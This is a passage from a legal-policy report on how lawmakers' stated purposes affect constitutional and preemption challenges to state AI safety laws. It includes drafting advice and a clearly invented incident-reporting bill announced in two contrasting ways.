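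Clear criteria, such as whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, would remove much of the problem but not all of it, because a regulator would still decide about one company at a time, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. If a president had called a developer's leaders "nut jobs" and the Commerce Department then refused to approve its model, the developer would have a retaliation claim regardless of what Congress had intended. It could also argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the department's safety reason was contrived. The government's best defense would be results from tests that other companies' models also had to pass.

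### Burdens on business in other states

Purpose also matters in two other objections to state laws, neither of which involves free speech. The first is based on the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, which courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses even when Congress has passed no law. The December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department's AI task force to sue states on this ground.

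A law's stated purpose can decide whether a court finds that it discriminates against interstate commerce. Hawaii once exempted two local drinks, a brandy made from a native shrub and pineapple wine, from its liquor tax. The state admitted that it wanted to help local producers, and in *Bacchus Imports v. Dias* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the exemption was discriminatory. A legislator who promoted an AI law as protection for the state's own companies against out-of-state rivals would give challengers the same kind of evidence.

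Newsom's remarks on SB 53 suggest national ambition more than protectionism. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* he wrote that the law would give Californians, "and by extension, the nation," greater confidence in AI. A challenger could call this an admission that California meant to regulate the whole country. That might have been a strong argument before *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all of the pork came from other states. The justices declined to strike down a law merely because it changed how people did business elsewhere, and treated deliberate discrimination against out-of-state businesses as the main concern. SB 53 is hard to describe as discriminatory in that sense, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

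New York can't make that argument, because most of the companies its law covers are based elsewhere. But the law doesn't protect a local competitor either. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though every producer was from out of state, because independent dealers from other states could still compete. The sponsors' remarks about oligarchs would not change this, since the word could describe New Yorkers too.

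### Searching for motives in preemption cases

The second objection is that federal law overrides the state's. There is currently no federal statute on frontier AI safety for a state law to conflict with, and the president cannot override state law with an executive order alone. None of the three bills that Transformer compared would displace stronger state laws. But a later Congress might preempt state rules on AI safety while leaving consumer protection to the states, and courts would then have to decide whether a given state law was a safety rule or a consumer protection rule.

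The Supreme Court faced a similar question about nuclear power in 1983. Federal law let only the federal government regulate radiation safety, and California had banned new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The Court upheld the ban because it accepted that the state's reason was economic. Virginia Uranium, which wanted to mine a large deposit in Virginia, later tried to use the same focus on purpose to overturn the state's ban on uranium mining. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states but regulates the processing of the ore, and the company said legislators had banned mining because they were afraid of processing.

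The company lost in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, refused to search for the legislators' real reasons. He warned that doing so would discourage open debate in state legislatures and encourage secrecy, and that two states with identical laws could get opposite results. Three other justices agreed that Virginia's law could stand but thought Gorsuch had said more about motive than the case required. One of them was Justice Elena Kagan, who had argued as a professor that judges look for motives all the time. The three dissenters would have let the company's claim go forward. Because only three justices joined Gorsuch's opinion, his warning is persuasive authority, not a majority holding.

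If courts did examine purpose in a preemption challenge, the record that protects SB 53 from a free speech challenge could hurt it. Its findings are almost entirely about catastrophic risk, which makes it hard to portray the law either as hostile to anyone's opinions or as consumer protection. By contrast, the modest consumer purpose of AB 2013 that troubled Bernal would be that law's best defense against preemption.

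## Drafting and explaining an AI safety law

Legislators can improve an AI safety law's chances in court through its text, the evidence they gather before voting, and what they say about it in public. The text matters most. Since *Reed*, the 2015 sign code case, a good purpose cannot save a law that regulates speech based on its subject, and courts would have struck down California's deepfake laws even if Governor Newsom had never posted about them. Public remarks matter more when the text is neutral, and most when an official is acting against a single company.

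### Writing the text

Findings should describe a harm unrelated to anyone's opinions, such as the theft of a model, an attack on a hospital's computers, or a product that doesn't do what the seller promised. Supreme Court precedent supports this fairly firmly. Five justices relied on Congress's findings when they held the cable law in *Turner* neutral, and the Court upheld the TikTok law partly because a House committee had written so much about data. Findings can also hurt a law's defense. In *Sorrell*, the justices used Vermont's complaints about drug marketers against the state. Legislators should also state who will use the information a law requires. Judge Bernal doubted that consumers' curiosity was a strong enough reason for California's training data law. A hospital's need for the information when deciding whether to renew a contract is a better reason.

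A law should choose which developers to cover based on what their models can do or the damage they could cause. Legal support for this is limited. The Supreme Court accepted TikTok's scale as part of the justification for treating it differently, but it was also worried about China. In *Minneapolis Star*, it struck down a tax on newspapers' ink and paper partly because only a few large papers paid it. Computing power is a usable proxy for capability and is easy to measure. Revenue has little to do with danger, so legislators who use it should explain that they are sparing small firms, and should still require something of a small firm with a very powerful model, as California does in SB 53.

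The advice to avoid exemptions that favor some speakers has stronger support. All nine justices voted to strike down Hialeah's ban on animal sacrifice, and the majority relied on the pattern of the ban's exemptions. Florida's theme-park clause, California's easier labeling rules for candidates and Colorado's exception for diversity recruiting all gave challengers evidence that more careful public statements would not have removed. Drafters can check each exemption against the harm described in the law's findings. In a law about stolen models, an exemption for software that only defends computer networks makes sense if reporting on it would help attackers, but an exemption for chatbots run by newspapers does not.

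The law on disclosures is the least settled. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect the disclosures to products, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They think judges may be drawing an unstated line between disclosures that tell people how a product works and those that suggest it is harmful. That line is unclear, since the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule in 2019 that shops warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket but later blocked warnings about cancer risks. Under any of these rulings, a state can probably ask a developer for the date it learned that someone had copied its model. Asking whether the model might deceive its users is much riskier. Keeping the answers confidential may not help, since the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to California's children's law even though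 the reports it required went to the attorney general and not to the public.

A law that requires developers to report only facts leaves out their own judgment of their risks, which regulators want and which may be the most useful thing developers could report. Legislators who want that judgment anyway should put it in a separate section with its own definitions, so that a court can strike it and keep the rest. In 2024, for example, Judge Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 but left its rule on spoken notices in effect. Colorado's drafters made that kind of split nearly impossible by basing almost every duty on one definition. Separate sections offer less protection against a finding that hostility produced the entire law, which is why Judge Hinkle saw nothing to save in Florida's.

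Some free speech advocates would tell legislators to write much less new law. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), urges them to start with existing laws against fraud, forgery, defamation and discrimination, and to fill real gaps with narrow rules about conduct. *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), slides prepared for Kentucky legislators that January, also recommends avoiding "AI-specific regulatory regimes." This is good advice on deepfakes, and Mendez's ruling supports it. It is less helpful on safety incidents, because computer crime laws punish someone who steals a model but don't require the developer to report the theft.

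### Building the record before the vote

Under the stricter tests, government lawyers cannot defend a law with a better reason they come up with after the lawsuit begins. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), about a state military college that excluded women, the Supreme Court required the state's justification to be genuine and not invented for litigation. *Edenfield* applies a similar rule to commercial speech. So legislators should hold hearings and collect incident reports and expert testimony before they vote. This advice is among the best supported in this report, although a law that faces only the most lenient review can survive without such a record.

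The record should also show which alternatives legislators considered and why they rejected them. AB 2839 failed in court because California could not show that narrower measures would not be enough, while the federal government defended the TikTok law by pointing to two years of failed negotiations. For incident reporting, a committee might examine voluntary reports, contracts that require developers to notify their customers, and the data breach laws that every state already has, then explain what each one misses. Breach laws, for instance, generally cover stolen personal information but not a stolen model.

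Such a file also helps the state if a supporter of the law makes a careless remark. The state could cite the TikTok ruling and use the file to show that the law would have passed anyway, though the Supreme Court stressed that the ruling was narrow.

Staff who summarize a bill should say which claims come from its supporters, since Bernal discounted a damaging phrase about bias only after tracing it to a union's letter. Legislators who reject an amendment because the bill already does what it asks should say so on the record. Otherwise a judge may conclude that the bill doesn't do it, as one could from Hawaii's rejection of an exemption for parody.

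### What to say, and when

A sponsor introducing a bill should describe the harm, who suffered it, and what the bill would require companies to do. She can name a company if its conduct is an example of the harm. Saying "the state learned about this theft from a newspaper" helps justify a reporting law, but saying "this company poisons young minds" gives people reason to distrust the law. Remarks made before the vote are the best evidence of why legislators acted, because those remarks could have influenced the vote.

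At the signing, a governor should describe what the bill does and check every example with the lawyers who will defend it. Newsom announced that he had made a parody video illegal, and a year later the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered it. Press offices should also check quotations from allies, because DeSantis's signing statement included remarks by legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislature may also rewrite a law after it is signed. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act complained about "oligarchs" six months after it passed but shortly before the legislature replaced most of its text, so a challenger could argue that the remarks bear on the current version. Courts disagree about how much weight to give such remarks when judging a statute. Hinkle gave them great weight, the Eleventh Circuit gave them none, and Judge Cronan upheld New York's disclosure law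 despite a hostile letter from its sponsors.

Caution matters most at enforcement, when an official is deciding one company's case. The Supreme Court was unanimous in *Vullo*, and Paxton's press release helped defeat his investigation of Media Matters. An agency should finish its review before announcing the violation, the provision the company broke and the evidence. It should send the same demands to companies in a similar position, and it should not mention the company's lobbying, its executives' politics or its chatbot's opinions. Hegseth, by contrast, announced the penalty against Anthropic four days before he signed the formal determination.

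*Vullo* also leaves officials free to criticize companies. It helps to keep that criticism separate from any measure, because a court cannot easily ignore an insult in the same document as the command. Judge Lin made this point about the posts on Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving, so separating the two is prudent but not always necessary. Separate documents also do little if the same official attacks a company's politics and fines it days later. It is safer to leave the decision to someone who took no part in the dispute.

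### One bill announced in two ways

Suppose a state passes an invented Model Incident Reporting Act. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The company must notify the state's emergency agency within 72 hours of learning any of the following:

- Someone has copied a model without permission.
- A model has run commands on computers that its users had no right to enter.
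- Police or a regulator have told the company that they are investigating a model's role in a death.

The report gives the model's name, the date, what happened and what the company has done since. The drafters changed an early version that required companies to say whether a model had "contributed to" a death, because that would have made them give an opinion about causes. The agency can fine companies for late reports.

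In the safety announcement, the governor says that local hospitals and utilities use these models, and that in March the state learned of a theft nine days after the developer did. She adds that the bill requires factual reports from every developer above the threshold, including two based in the state. She says a committee first tried relying on voluntary reports, but only four of eleven companies sent any.

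Larkmoor is an invented developer from another state. In the Larkmoor announcement, she says its founder spent millions fighting the bill and its chatbot teaches children to despise their country. She also says the new law will teach the company a lesson and "give our own startups a chance."

| Claim against the state | Safety announcement | Larkmoor announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Helps the state, by showing a substantial interest | Hurts a little, but the questions in the report matter more |
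| Strict scrutiny because of purpose | Gives the challenger nothing to quote | Hurts, except where courts refuse to consider lawmakers' motives |
| Retaliation, if the agency later fines Larkmoor | Helps | Hurts badly |
| Bill of attainder | No effect | Almost no effect |
| Vagueness | Helps or hurts, depending on the March example | No effect |
| Discrimination against out-of-state business | Helps a little | Hurts |
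| Preemption by a later federal safety law | Hurts | Almost no effect |

Larkmoor would probably lose a compelled speech claim after either announcement, because the reports contain dates and events, which it can state without agreeing with the governor. The outcome of the purpose claim is less certain. The governor's words are direct evidence, but she spoke for herself after legislators had voted, courts presume that legislatures act in good faith, and the committee's file suggests that the bill would have passed anyway. The same speech by the sponsor on the floor would be stronger evidence of why the legislature acted.

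The main risk comes a year later, when the agency fines Larkmoor for a late report. If the governor appoints the agency's director, Larkmoor can argue that the fine is the lesson the governor promised to teach it. The agency's best answer would be a dated list showing that other companies paid the same fine for the same delay. Larkmoor's claim would be much weaker, as X's was in New York, if a legislator with no power over the agency had made the speech.

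The safety announcement also creates legal risks. If the model stolen in March was too small to meet the threshold, the governor has misdescribed the law, and a challenger will cite her mistake as evidence that the law is too unclear to understand. If Congress later reserves AI safety rules for the federal government, her emphasis on safety will make it harder to defend the Act as consumer protection.

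### Passing the same law again

Because the two announcements concern identical text, one could object that courts reward tact. Justice Hugo Black made a version of this objection in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). After losing a lawsuit over segregation, Jackson, Mississippi, desegregated its parks but closed four public swimming pools and gave up its lease on a fifth, which the YMCA went on running for whites only. The city council said it could not run integrated pools safely and economically. The Court upheld the closings 5–4. Black wrote that it was futile to strike down a law for its supporters' bad motives, because the council could pass it again for different reasons. Later cases, including *Arlington Heights*, undermined the idea that motive is irrelevant (Eisenberg, "Palmer v. Thompson," 1986), but they did not answer Black's point about passing the law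 again.

Dorf (2016), in *Even a Dog*, gives the example of a legislature that puts a sewage plant in a mostly Black neighborhood out of racial hostility. He asks whether, if a court strikes the law down, legislators can pass it again while keeping quiet about their reasons, and whether they must wait a year, a decade or forever. The governor in the invented example could face the same questions. If a judge blocked the Act because of the Larkmoor announcement, the legislature could pass it again with the same text, she could make the safety announcement, and the state would be in a stronger position.

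Fallon (2016), in *Constitutionally Forbidden Legislative Intent*, and Coenen (2023), in *The Ends and Endings of Government-Motive Analysis*, both observe that current doctrine is inconsistent, since a forbidden motive sometimes voids a law and sometimes only brings stricter review. Fallon proposes a partial remedy. He argues that courts should never strike down a law solely because of what legislators intended, but should scrutinize it more closely if a majority shared a forbidden intention, or if a minority's intention sufficiently affected the law's social meaning. He draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the actor's aim. On this view, a doctor considering a dose of painkiller that might kill the patient should ask whether the relief justifies the risk, not what she intends.

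Under Fallon's rule, the Larkmoor announcement would at most lead a court to apply a harder test to the reporting Act. The Act has a fair chance of passing that test because it requires only facts and the committee documented the need. This is a good reason to draft every AI safety law as if a court might apply strict scrutiny.

Dorf calls Fallon's case "not proven." He argues that a law that fails closer scrutiny raises the same puzzle, because legislators could wait a while, pass it again quietly and have it judged under the easier test. He also warns that Scanlon's reasoning would disrupt other areas of law, including the laws of war, which distinguish between aiming at civilians and knowingly harming them in a proportionate attack on a military target.

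A sincere purpose shapes a law's text. In 1957 Alabama redrew the boundaries of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure that excluded nearly all of the city's Black voters and none of its white ones. No speech could have justified that map, and the Supreme Court later explained in *O'Brien* that its ruling against the boundaries rested on their inevitable effect, not on anyone's motive. Similarly, Florida's social media law would still fine platforms for banning candidates if DeSantis had never made his remarks. Legislators who wanted only consistent moderation would have written a different law.

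This answer works less well for a law that fits two purposes equally well, such as the reporting Act, because officials' remarks may be the only visible sign of whether it was passed for safety or out of a grudge. But to pass the law again, sponsors would have to win the votes a second time, with opponents who now know what to ask. The Trump administration was allowed to give an honest reason and try again to add a citizenship question to the census, but it gave up.

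### What the advice costs voters

Voters are owed a candid account of why a law passed, but careful officials may give them less of one. After the Supreme Court ruled for the Colorado baker because of a commissioner's remarks, the Law and Religion Forum (2018) suggested that such rulings might lead commission members to say nothing and to keep their written decisions short and inscrutable. Kendrick and Schwartzman (2018), in *The Etiquette of Animus*, object that the Court put the appearance of respect ahead of reasons for resolving the conflict between religious liberty and antidiscrimination law.

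Sponsors of most AI safety laws can explain their reasons publicly with little legal risk. A sponsor can tell voters that a company hid an accident, that it put profits ahead of safety, or that she wants the industry to spend more on security. She endangers the law mainly by saying that she wants to punish a company for its opinions. If that really is her reason, both voters and the court should know it.

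An adviser who learns that a bill's real target is a chatbot's politics should tell the sponsors to drop the provision or the bill. Rewriting the press release instead would mislead the public, and it might not work if an agency's emails about the bill came out in court, as Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's did in the census citizenship question case.

Governor Polis's letter criticizing the Colorado law he had just signed gave xAI something to quote. But it also informed the public about the law's flaws and gave legislators something to work on for two years. If he had taken this section's advice too literally, he would have signed the bill and said nothing, and Colorado would have been worse off.

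Nelson's *Judicial Review of Legislative Purpose* (2008) shows that for most of American history judges avoided looking for hidden purposes behind laws, because they did not think courts could do much to enforce limits on legislators' reasons. Voters could still punish legislators for bad reasons at the next election, but only if they knew about them.

### Whether a clean record cures an earlier one

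The law on whether a state can reenact a law after an official has stated an improper purpose for it is most developed in cases about race. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes, because its drafters had meant to exclude Black voters. The Court did not decide whether Alabama could later adopt the same provision for a proper reason.

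In *Cleansing Animus*, Araiza (2023) distinguishes laws that have simply stayed on the books, which courts judge by the original motive, from laws that a later legislature has passed again. He argues that judges reviewing a reenacted law should use the *Arlington Heights* factors, including the history and any unusual procedure, to look for the later legislature's intent. He limits his argument to equal protection, so it is only a guide for speech cases.

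A court may readily find that amending a law removed the taint of its original discriminatory purpose, as happened with Mississippi's constitution. In 1890 its drafters listed the crimes that would take away a person's right to vote, choosing ones they associated with Black defendants. The state amended the list in 1950 and 1968. According to Justia's *Harness v. Watson* (2022), the Fifth Circuit held that the later version had removed the taint and that the challengers had not shown racism behind the 1968 vote. Seven of the 17 judges dissented, objecting that a virtually all-white group had re-enacted the list. Sheffield (2024) argues that, even if re-enactment can cure a law, the court should have considered who took part.

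Other scholars want stronger evidence of change. Murray (2022), in *Discriminatory Taint*, would examine the continuity between the old and new policies to distinguish a real break from what he calls laundering. Chin (2025) would ask whether the state had tried in good faith to find the racist laws still on its books. The Supreme Court has lately moved the other way. In *Abbott v. Perez*, the Texas redistricting case, it did not require the state to prove that its intentions had changed.

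In cases about religious displays, courts have come closest to explaining what officials must do to cure an improper purpose. In *McCreary County v. ACLU* (2005), two Kentucky counties hung the Ten Commandments in their courthouses and, after being sued, surrounded them with other documents. The Court was not convinced that the counties' purpose had changed, though it said their past conduct would not taint them forever. Take Care's *Out Damned Spot What Cure for Unconstitutional Animus* describes a later Tenth Circuit test, under which a cure must be purposeful, public and at least as persuasive as the original endorsement of religion.

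If courts borrowed that test for AI laws, the governor who attacked Larkmoor on television would have to disown her reason just as publicly, and a footnote in the state's brief would not be enough. The legislature could hold new hearings or, better still, also change the law's text, as Colorado did when it dropped the definition that xAI had challenged. An agency would need a new review by someone who had not joined in the attack, and it would have to withdraw the original order before issuing a new one, which the Pentagon did not do with Anthropic.
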